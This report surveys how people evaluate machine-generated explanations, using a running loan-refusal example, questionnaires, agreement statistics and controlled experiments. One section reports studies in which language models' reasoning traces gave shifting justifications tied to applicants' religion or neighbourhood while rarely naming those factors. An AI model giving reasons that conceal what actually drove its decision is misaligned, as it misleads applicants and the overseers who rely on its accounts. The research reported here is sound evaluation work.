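# How People Are Asked to Judge Machine-Generated Explanations, and What the Results Show

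## What makes a machine-generated explanation good

In the study of artificial intelligence, an explanation is anything that people see as the reason for a model's output or as an account of how the model works. It may be a chart of which inputs mattered, a comparable past case, or a paragraph that the model wrote about its own answer. The field that builds and tests explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Some of the demand for explanations comes from law. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, point to the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and to the European Union's data protection rules, which let people ask for "meaningful information about the logic" of some automated decisions. The rest comes from people who have to decide, case by case, whether to take an AI's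 advice.

An explanation could help people accept an AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones, or it could make all the answers look better, including the wrong ones. Finding out which happens requires experiments with people and some agreement on what a good explanation is.

### One refusal, explained six ways

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and already owes £8,000. Here is what the applicant might read under each of the main kinds of explanation.

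| Kind | What the applicant might read |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Existing debts: −7. Income: −4. Years in current job: +2. |
| Rule | The model refuses anyone who earns under £45,000 and owes more than £5,000. |
| Example | A past customer who earned £31,000 and owed £7,500 did not repay. |
| Counterfactual | With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan. |
| Self-explanation | I refused this application because the debts are high for the income. |
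| Reasoning trace | Income is £30,000. Debts are £8,000. Another loan would stretch the budget too far. Refuse. |

A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output, and in which direction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to get the scores. One is to delete or replace an input and record how much the output changes. Another, used by the popular method LIME, is to fit a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single case and take the scores from the simple model. With images and text, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the input.

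A rule may be the model itself, if the bank's model is made of if-then statements, or it may only approximate a more complex model. An example can be the nearest past case, as in the table, or a prototype, meaning a typical member of the group the model assigned the applicant to.

The counterfactual in the table comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which defines the form as a statement that the model gave this score because certain variables had these values, and would have given a different score if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. But a decision can have several counterfactuals, and the smallest change is not always one the applicant can make. Under the rule in the table, paying the debts down to £5,000 would also change the decision,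 and most people would find that easier than getting a £15,000 raise. The advice also depends on the bank keeping the same model until the applicant comes back, an assumption that *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) makes explicit.

Language models produce both self-explanations and reasoning traces, and the two can look identical, but a self-explanation is written after the answer and a reasoning trace before it. In Sun's notation, a model that explains itself afterwards first draws an answer *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the application, and then an explanation *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*). A reasoning model first draws the trace *r* from *p*(*r* | *x*), and then the answer from *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*). A trace can therefore influence the answer, which text written afterwards cannot, but it may not include everything that influenced the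 answer.

### Four qualities that come apart

Researchers have proposed a great many ways for an explanation to be good. Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth went through 160 publications and found nearly 250 proposed properties, according to Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. Many of the names overlap. Four qualities cover most of what the experiments with people are after:

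- **Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. Some authors call it fidelity or correctness.
- **Plausibility** is how convincing or sensible an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful.
- **Comprehensibility** is how well a reader can understand what it says.
- **Usefulness** is how much it improves what a person can do, such as predict the model or make a decision.

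The loan case shows why these should not be treated as one thing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many papers conflated the first two.

An explanation can be readable and plausible but leave out what mattered. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of loan applications that differed in one respect, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often over 2,500 applications. In one pair, the debt-to-income ratio was described as an insurmountable concern in the trace behind the refusal, but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the trace behind the approval. Either trace would satisfy a reader who saw only that one. Religion appeared as a reason in only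 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. One flipped pair would prove little, since a language model can vary from run to run, but a lopsided pattern over thousands of applications is hard to attribute to chance.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, found something similar with real mortgage applications and four small open models. They presented 8,373 applications twice, changing only the neighbourhood's relative income and its share of minority residents. In New York, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications when they were placed in Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications when they were placed in white neighbourhoods. The models had to pick their reasons from nine standard codes, such as credit history or collateral, none of which names the neighbourhood. This partly explains why the models didn't cite the neighbourhood, but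 not why their reasons changed with it. When a model refused both versions of an application, it usually listed more reasons for the minority neighbourhood. This held even for Mistral-7B, whose refusal rates hardly differed.

One of the nine codes is "Other". Anyone can read it, and it may well be true, but an applicant can do nothing with it. "Your credit score was too low" is better, but it still doesn't suggest what to do next. Usefulness depends on what the reader wants. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for the person receiving an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to get a different one next time. A counterfactual about income helps a lot with the third aim, but evidence that religion changed the outcome would be far more useful for contesting the decision.

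Faithfulness can also come without plausibility. Wachter and colleagues imagine someone who thinks Capricorns are more trustworthy. If a bank's model had picked up that quirk, "you would have got the loan if you were a Capricorn" would be a faithful explanation, easy to follow and absurd. Comprehensibility can go missing too. A printout of every number inside the model leaves nothing out, but there may be millions of them and no applicant could read it. (Jargon does the reverse: a sentence about calibrated default probabilities may reassure an applicant who could not say what it means.)

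Even a faithful, simple explanation may not help. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed people highlights that marked exactly what a simulated AI was using. Only some of the people could then predict its decisions much better than chance.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg invented an example, adapted here to lending. A loan officer sees a model's verdict on an application letter, with some of the text highlighted. The software highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The officer learns to distrust verdicts that come with highlighted punctuation and makes better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its verdict. No real system's highlights would separate right from wrong verdicts this cleanly, but Jacovi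 and Goldberg point out that any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will produce a weaker version of the same effect.

So neither better decisions nor a reader's approval proves that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers instead test faithfulness on the model, for instance by erasing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. These tests measure degrees of faithfulness, because any explanation short enough to read is a simplification. The result also depends on the test used. Sun trained language models to score better on one measure of the faithfulness of reasoning traces, but the gains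 did not reliably carry over to other measures.

A related confusion is between expected and actual usefulness. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants read 32 loan scenarios and picked which of two pieces of feedback they thought would be more useful to the customer. Their choices show what onlookers expect to help, but not whether it does, since no customer took the advice and applied again.

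### Experts, lay people, or nobody

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divided tests of explanations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. Later papers still use the scheme.

The most demanding tests have experts do real tasks, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation. For example, a bank's loan officers would decide real applications while researchers measured whether the explanations helped them catch the model's errors. An important comparison is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. This kind of test is slow and expensive, but it directly measures whether the explanations serve their purpose.

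Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task that is meant to keep the essence of the real one. They might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they read an application with its explanation and predict the model's decision. In counterfactual simulation, they see a decision with its explanation and work out what the model would do if the application changed, or what change would reverse the decision. These tests allow large samples and suit general questions, such as which explanations people grasp when they are short of time. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) describes an early test in which people understood a model's decisions faster and more accurately from independent if-then rules than from a competing rule format.

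Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a computed score as a proxy for quality, such as the number of inputs an explanation lists or the result of the erasure test. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the score tracks something people need, but they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. The first condition is hard to meet in a field where 0.7% of papers validate their explanations on people, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025).

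Doshi-Velez and Kim meant the three kinds of evaluation to inform each other. Real work should determine which features the simplified task has to keep, and the computed scores should reflect how people do in practice. A simplified task that replaces the real decision is called a proxy task, and it can differ from the real decision in ways such as what people need to know and how much time they have. A rejected applicant needs the reasons for one decision, while an auditor looking for discrimination needs the pattern across all of them. An officer with a queue of cases has minutes for each, while a regulator may have weeks. If an explanation helps students predict a toy model without time pressure, that is only weak evidence that it would help any of these people.

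### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is an action. A loan officer relies on the model when she adopts its recommendation or hands part of her work over to it, and an observer can count how often she does. Her trust is harder to measure, and researchers mostly ask about it in questionnaires. Trust and reliance often occur together, but Stumpf and colleagues write that reliance can indicate trust without entailing it. For example, an officer may follow every recommendation because her manager insists on it, even though she thinks the model is very poor.

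A bank should want its officers' trust in an AI model to be calibrated, meaning high where the model is reliable and low where it is not. Suppose the model is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 60% of the self-employed. A well-calibrated officer relies on it for the first group and checks its work on the second. She can err by accepting wrong advice (overreliance) or by rejecting right advice (underreliance). An explanation that simply makes her agree more often will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, and a higher average on a trust questionnaire cannot show which change was larger. To reduce both, the explanation has to differ in some way she can notice between cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

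Researchers have several formulas for the two errors, and all of them require knowing which advice was wrong. This is hard to know in lending, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Checking the test itself

Researchers also need to validate a test's protocol, meaning its task, questions and scoring. For example, if they ask people to rate how clear a refusal letter is, validating the protocol means checking four things.

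If one rater gives the letter a 2 and another gives it a 6, the average may not reflect either rater's judgment. Measures of inter-rater reliability quantify how closely raters agree.

Results should be repeatable. The same letter should get much the same score a week later, or when the question is worded slightly differently. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people use together with AI, adds internal consistency, meaning that questions about the same quality should get similar answers. A whole experiment should also give similar results with new participants, but Stumpf and colleagues record few such replications in explainable AI.

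A measure has construct validity if it tracks what it claims to measure. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), the evidence for this is that the score correlates with measures of related things and does not correlate with measures of unrelated ones. A protocol can produce very consistent scores and still lack construct validity. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for a detector of fake reviews, used questionnaire scales for qualities such as satisfaction and cognitive load. The scales' internal consistency was acceptable, with Cronbach's alpha (a standard index that usually runs from 0 to 1) between .71 and .88. But many pairs of scales correlated so strongly that the data could not separate the qualities being measured. Participants may have been reporting the same general impression on several scales.

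One test of a score is whether it predicts performance on the real task. Psychologists say a score has predictive validity when it forecasts an outcome that matters, and *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the term "ecological validity" for results that carry over to real settings. For the refusal letter, a study would check whether applicants who got the letters rated clearest went on to fix the right problem.

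A few terms recur in these experiments. Each participant sees one version of the explanation in a between-subjects design and every version in a within-subjects design. A control condition leaves out the thing being tested. Usually, some participants get the AI's output with no explanation, or with a placebic one, which looks like an explanation but carries no relevant information. Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before collecting data, as Baer and colleagues did, so that researchers can't choose an analysis after seeing which one gives the result they want.

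Such design choices can change the results. Binns and colleagues asked people how fair they found automated decisions, including loan refusals, under four styles of explanation. When 325 participants were split into groups that each saw a single style or none, the style made little difference to most of the ratings. When another 65 people saw the same applicant turned down by four lenders, each with a different style of explanation, the ratings differed clearly, and explanations that cited a similar past case were rated worst. People who apply to several lenders may well make that comparison, but the first result is the better guide for someone who has a letter from only one bank and so has nothing to compare it with.

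## Ratings and questionnaires

Binns and colleagues asked people what they thought of the lenders' explanations. Opinions are about the easiest evidence to collect on an explanation, and there are several ways to ask for them.

### Scales, choices and rankings

*An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI* (Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral, 2023) divides human evaluation into steps. Researchers first decide what the explanation is for and who should judge it. They then teach participants how to read it, since someone who has never seen a heatmap may not know what the colours mean. After this training, participants begin the tasks. To rate an explanation, a participant looks at an input, the model's output and one explanation, and marks an answer on a scale. To choose between explanations, a participant sees several for the same output and picks the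 best one or ranks them.

Most of the scales are Likert scales. Participants read a statement, such as "this explanation has enough detail", and pick a step on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers turn the steps into numbers and usually average them. A scale can also be a set of questions. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people each judged 12 counterfactual explanations by answering five questions about each, including whether it was understandable, plausible and satisfying. The four answers ran from "definitely yes" to "definitely no" with no neutral option, though people could also answer "I don't know".

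What a rating measures depends on the question. Asking whether an explanation is plausible measures its plausibility, but asking whether it is understandable measures whether people feel they understand it, and asking whether it is useful measures how useful they expect it to be. None of these questions can measure faithfulness, because participants can't see what the model did.

The best rating on a scale is sometimes in the middle. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), and the explanations they found most satisfying tended to score near 0.

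In a pairwise preference test, participants see two explanations of the same output and choose one. This avoids a problem with rating scales, where two people with the same opinion may give different scores. The usual result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that each explanation won. But a win rate is relative, so if a bank compares two refusal letters, one can have a high win rate even if both are useless.

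The number of pairs also grows quickly. Comparing *n* explanations takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the six explanations of the loan refusal would need 15. Ranking all six at once is faster, but it forces people to order explanations they may find equally good, and it doesn't show how much they prefer the first to the second.

### Comparing explanations with people's own

Researchers can also ask people to produce explanations themselves. A loan officer might read an application letter and the verdict on it, then highlight the words that justify the verdict. Researchers then measure how much her highlights overlap with the software's. A common measure is intersection over union, which is the number of words both highlighted divided by the number at least one highlighted. If she highlights four words, the software highlights five, and three are the same, then six different words are highlighted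 and the score is 3/6, or 0.5.

The same calculation works for areas of an image. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of 62 studies, found six that compared heatmaps on medical images with regions people had annotated. For written explanations, people write their own reasons, and researchers score how closely the model's text matches them.

These scores measure plausibility. The officer marked the words that would justify the verdict to her, so her highlights contain no information about the model. If the model refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, a faithful explanation would highlight the postcode and score close to zero, while an unfaithful one that highlighted the debts would score well. A low score is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the explanation is wrong or that the model used strange evidence, which is a large part of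 what people want explanations to reveal.

Overlap can measure faithfulness when researchers know what decided the output. Baer and colleagues could control how faithful their highlights were because they had constructed both the data and the decisions. Overlap is less reliable with a trained model, which can score well on constructed data without using the feature its designers intended.

### Measuring agreement between raters

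When two people sort the same items into categories, they will agree on some of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters label 100 refusal letters as clear or unclear.

| | Rater B: clear | Rater B: unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: clear | 55 | 15 | 70 |
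| Rater A: unclear | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 80 letters, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. If each rater had kept the same totals but assigned the labels at random, both raters would have said "clear" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of the letters and "unclear" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. That makes *p*ₑ 0.54, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

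Now suppose that each rater calls 90 letters clear, and that both call 80 of the same letters clear but never agree that a letter is unclear and needs rewriting. They still agree 80% of the time, but chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is about −0.11.

Baer and colleagues had two coders read what 200 participants wrote about the AI's rule and mark each answer as correct, incorrect or no rule. The coders agreed on 173 answers (86.5%), for a kappa of .745. They also marked whether each participant had described only the heatmap, agreeing on 194 answers (97%), for a kappa of .841. The second kappa is only a little higher because chance agreement was also much higher. Calculated from the kappas, chance agreement was about 47% for the first question and 81% for the second.

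Ordinary kappa treats ratings of 5 and 6 as the same degree of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 7, so researchers often use a weighted version for rating scales. Low agreement is a problem when two coders are checking whether someone named the right rule, but it isn't necessarily one when two applicants are asked whether a letter satisfied them, because each is reporting their own reaction.

### Two questionnaires and the evidence behind them

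Many researchers write their own questions for each study, which makes results hard to compare. Two ready-made questionnaires are the usual alternatives.

The first is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Paraphrased, the items include:

- I know how the system works from this explanation.
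- It has enough detail.
- It seems complete.
- It tells me how to use the system.
- It shows me how accurate the system is.

Hoffman and colleagues drafted nine items after reading the psychological literature, and 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers marked each item as essential, useful or unnecessary. Their scoring method normally counts only "essential" votes, but they also counted "useful" ones. Scores can range from −1 to 1, and they cite 0.50 as the minimum acceptable average. The average score was 0.60 among computer scientists but only 0.43 among people with PhDs. They nonetheless considered this reasonably high agreement.

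They then dropped the item about irrelevant details, which many respondents had found confusing. It was the only item where agreement lowered the explanation's score, so without it, someone who agrees with every item gives a perfect score.

Next, eight students and junior researchers rated good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, which Hoffman and colleagues call a marginally significant difference. Eight items scored from 1 to 5 can total at most 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version or scoring. The bad explanations contained irrelevant details and false statements, so a scale could pass this test and still miss the subtler faults of a real AI explanation.

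Later users of the scale have reported little beyond internal consistency. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), Cronbach's alpha was 0.746, which is adequate. The wording of the last item also varies. In that paper, it is about how trustworthy the system is, while in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), it is about whether the explanations let the user judge when to trust the model and when not to. Of all the items, this second version is closest to what a bank would want to know, although people who believe they can tell good advice from bad may be wrong. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) presents a seven-item scale without this item. It also warns that satisfied people may have a piecemeal or flawed understanding.

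Baer and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the scale was widely used but had never been psychometrically validated, and no full validation seems to have appeared since. A full validation would require collecting many users' answers about real AI explanations, analyzing whether the items measure one quality or several, and checking the answers against what the users understood.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, object that the scale was not designed for untrained people, and they tested a questionnaire of their own. After 286 people had answered questions with a virtual assistant's help, a factor analysis grouped the questionnaire items into transparency, usability and simulatability. The combined score correlated with trust and, more weakly, with performance. But they chose and tested the items using the same people, and left future studies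 to check whether the result holds for others.

The second questionnaire is the System Causability Scale. In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) use "causability" to mean how well an explanation helps a person understand causes. They modelled their ten items on the System Usability Scale, a quick 1986 questionnaire about software. People say, for example, whether the explanations helped them understand causes, whether they could change the level of detail, whether they needed help, and whether the explanations arrived in good time.

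The score is the sum of ten ratings from 1 to 5, divided by 50. As an illustration, one doctor rated a calculator of heart-disease risk and gave it 43 points, or 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.20, and someone who is neutral about everything gives 0.60, so 0.86 is less impressive than it looks. The total also mixes very different things. A clear explanation that arrives late can tie with a confusing one that arrives at once. Half the statements in the usability scale are unfavourable to the software, but all ten here are favourable, so this scale also rewards explanations shown to agreeable people. (Holzinger and colleagues themselves caution that the steps of a Likert scale may not be equally far apart, which makes adding them up questionable.)

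This scale has also had little testing. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) found only one small pilot study in medicine, and *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) points out that the scale's design put brevity ahead of validity. For an Italian translation, described in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025), experts judged each item. The researchers then removed the item about whether most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly and reworded three others. The experts' judgments are evidence about whether experts find the questions suitable, but it is still unknown whether people with high scores have understood any causes.

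Both questionnaires contain items that participants may be unable to answer. A refused applicant, for example, can hardly know whether the bank's data covered every relevant cause. Baer and colleagues left out two items of the satisfaction scale because their participants could not know how accurate the simulated AI was or how to use it.

Answers to different questions can also be closely correlated. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, satisfaction and understandability correlated at about .99, a pattern psychologists call a halo effect.

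### The Social Security experiment

A simple way to test a questionnaire is to give people an explanation that contains no information, called a placebic explanation, and see whether they notice. The idea goes back to the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found in 1978 that people would accept an empty reason for a request if the request caused them little inconvenience. AI researchers use placebic explanations to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation at all.

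Earlier results with this control were mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites one team that found placebic explanations of healthy-eating recommendations raised trust as much as real ones, and another that found people's confidence differed between meaningful and meaningless heatmaps.

Their own experiment used American Social Security pensions. People can start drawing these between the ages of 62 and 70, and the monthly payment grows the longer they wait. The 189 online participants had to choose the filing ages that would bring the people in each scenario the most money over their lifetimes. In the practice section, everyone worked through ten scenarios and learned after each one what the best ages were and how far off they had been. Then the three groups, of 63 people each, got different things:

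- **No explanation:** nothing more.
- **Placebic:** text with no new information, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run.
- **Actionable:** a reason that applies to other cases too, for example that this person will live long and should file later to get larger monthly payments.

The researchers wrote both kinds of explanation themselves and based the actionable ones on a public pension calculator. The test section had ten new scenarios and no explanations. Participants earned a bonus for each answer, reduced by a quarter of the maximum for every year of error.

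| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The actionable group made significantly smaller errors in the test than the placebic group. Its advantage over the group with no explanation was not quite significant (*p* = .073), although it earned significantly larger bonuses than both. So the evidence that good explanations beat empty ones is stronger than the evidence that they beat none. The effect was also modest, since people who had read ten useful explanations were still wrong by two and a half years on average. The placebic explanations didn't help, as that group and the group with no explanation performed equivalently, within the margins the researchers set.

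Participants then rated their agreement with nine statements on a seven-point scale. The two groups that had seen explanations gave the AI agent satisfaction ratings within half a point of each other. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction surveys alone cannot show whether explanations support understanding. That is probably right, but this comparison supports it less than it seems to, because two of the three statements about the agent were about enjoyment, and it isn't surprising that people can enjoy an agent without learning from it.

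The other ratings are less clear. On three statements about how much the explanations had helped, the researchers could show neither a difference between the groups nor an equivalence. The ratings favoured the actionable explanations by 0.30 standard deviations. Judging from the reported averages, the groups' test errors differed by about twice that, and an experiment of this size could easily miss the smaller difference. The ratings may simply have been less sensitive than the test.

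The placebic group, which saw empty explanations, was no more satisfied with the practice section than the group that saw none, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

People who made smaller errors rated the practice section and the explanations more highly, with correlations of −.39 and −.32 between rating and error. But participants saw their errors and bonuses after every test scenario, before they filled in the survey, so some may have based their ratings on how well they had scored. An applicant who reads a refusal letter from a bank gets no such feedback.

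### Why explanations can feel clearer than they are

People overrate their understanding partly because of the illusion of explanatory depth, which the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named in 2002. They asked students to rate how well they understood how various devices work, write out a detailed explanation, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. The illusion appeared for causal explanations, but not for facts, stories or procedures. If you don't know the capital of a country, you notice as soon as you try to name it, but you may not notice a missing step in a mechanism until you try to describe the whole thing.

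An explanation of a single AI decision can easily produce this illusion. An applicant who reads that her debts were too high may feel that she knows how the bank's model works. If someone then asks whether the model would have accepted her with the same debts and a slightly higher income, she may realise that she doesn't know. According to Shymanski and colleagues, a 2021 study by Michael Chromik and colleagues found that people who had seen explanations of individual decisions, especially people without expertise, overrated their understanding and lowered their ratings after a test of what they knew about the model.

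The timing of a questionnaire therefore affects what its ratings measure. Ratings given before a test show how much people think they have understood, and most people would act on an explanation in that same untested state. People are better informed when they give ratings after a test, but partly because they have just found out how they did. Even then, their ratings may not match their performance. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, where people rated the explanations at the end, their ratings tracked how well they had predicted the AI only when the explanations were fully correct.

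### What ratings are good for

Ratings are cheap to collect. Participants in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* typically spent 15 minutes and earned £2.75 each, which comes to about £460 for some 10,000 answers, before any fees. For a similar sum, a bank could test twenty versions of a refusal letter, discard the ones that people find confusing, and run expensive experiments only on the rest.

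People must also be willing to read an explanation for it to help them. *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, 2026) cites evidence that too much information about a technology can overwhelm its users and make them less willing to use it. A test that requires participants to study every explanation would miss this, because outside the experiment many of them would stop reading.

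Some questions are about people's experience itself. Hein and colleagues built one scale for how much people want to know about a technology and another for how much they feel they have been told, and developed them in three studies with 191, 23 and 73 participants. They state that neither scale measures whether anyone has understood the technology, but designers can still use the gap between the two scores. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale counts completeness in an explanation's favor, and some users don't want a complete explanation. Similarly, a bank that wants to know whether its refusal letters come across as insulting has to ask the people who receive them.

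## Experiments in which the true explanation is known

Applicants can tell a bank whether its refusal letters are insulting, but not whether the letters accurately explain the model's decisions, because they can't see how the model reached those decisions.

### The case against asking people

Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that people can only judge whether an explanation is plausible, and that tests of faithfulness should leave human judgment out. Their rule also excludes scoring explanations against ones that people have written, and counting users' better decisions as evidence of faithfulness. The worst case they describe is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible explanation for the model's real reasoning.

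*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) tested reports that language models wrote about another model's predictions of dementia. Kamalov hid some of each patient's test results, collected the reports' statements about whether a missing result would change the prediction, and then restored the result to see whether it did. Only 27% to 41% of these statements were correct until Kamalov added a step that checked them against the prediction model. Human annotators only helped to validate the software that extracted the statements. The experiment tested whether the reports were faithful, but not what doctors would do with an unfaithful report.

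Researchers can study how faithfulness affects people by fixing the true explanation in advance, showing people faithful and unfaithful explanations, and measuring what they do. Nobody has to judge faithfulness, because the researchers control it. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, which covers how to measure faithfulness but not its effects on people.

### Finding the right bump

Baer and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled experiment of this kind and published it in March 2026. Participants saw a jagged curve with a heatmap over it and predicted whether an AI would put the curve in Class A or Class B. There was no AI. The researchers made each curve by adding a peak or a valley, 30 points long, to a random walk of 200 points. An added peak meant Class A and an added valley meant Class B. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to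 find the added one.

One group saw fully correct heatmaps, which marked the bump. For three other groups, the researchers slid the marked region sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the bump and the rest covered an irrelevant stretch of the curve. The colours, noise and smoothing were the same for everyone. Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps of only one quality. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

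| Overlap with the bump | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of .500. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many of the others stayed near chance, a split that the averages don't show. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Worse heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who figured out the task, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

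An ordinary significance test checks whether a drop in accuracy is larger than chance would easily produce. A non-significant result can mean that there was no drop or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Baer and colleagues therefore added a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a drop large enough to matter. They set the threshold at a drop of .10, or two extra mistakes in 20 curves.

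Accuracy fell by .066 (standard error about .042) when overlap dropped from 100% to 85%. That estimate is 1.6 standard errors from no drop and 0.8 from a drop of .10, and either distance had to be about 1.7 to be significant. The data are therefore compatible with no harm and also with more than two extra mistakes. This result is inconclusive, so it is not evidence that a heatmap can be 15% off without reducing accuracy.

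Accuracy fell by only .019 between the 70% and 55% groups, and the test ruled out a drop of .10. Baer and colleagues suggest that below some threshold between 100% and 70%, further errors make little difference. But the 70% group was only .044 above chance, so accuracy could hardly have dropped by .10 unless worse heatmaps pushed people below chance. The plateau may therefore be a floor effect. The experiment also had no group without a heatmap, so it's unclear whether a 70% heatmap is useless or distracts people from something they might otherwise have found.

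Only 37 of the 200 participants could name the right rule afterwards. One reason is that even a perfect heatmap showed people only where to look, so they still had to work out which pattern mattered. Another is that 23 people described only the heatmap, for instance by writing that the AI focused on the hot areas. With the less accurate heatmaps, people could also describe the marked region well, for example as an upward trend, and still have the wrong rule. Some people may also have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. Of the 23 people who predicted best in the fully correct group, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none.

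People's ratings tracked their accuracy only in the fully correct group, and users of a real system don't know which group they would be in. Even in the fully correct group, the correlations ranged from only .28 to .43. In the 55% group, where accuracy was barely above chance, 37% of people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct group.

### Flaws planted in the training data

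Earlier experiments used trained models and planted the flaw in the data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag onto the X-rays of one age group in a set of hand images. A model trained on such images can identify that age group by the tag instead of the bones. The researchers planted stripes and blurred backgrounds in the same way, then tested whether the models relied on these signals. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to the contaminated class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

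They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap, scores for how much the model depended on certain named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced the output. The researchers warned one group about possible false signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median answers:

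| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people given both the warning and the concept scores tended to reject the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for finding a flaw that people didn't already suspect. This is almost inevitable for concept scores, since somebody has to think of a concept before the software can test it.

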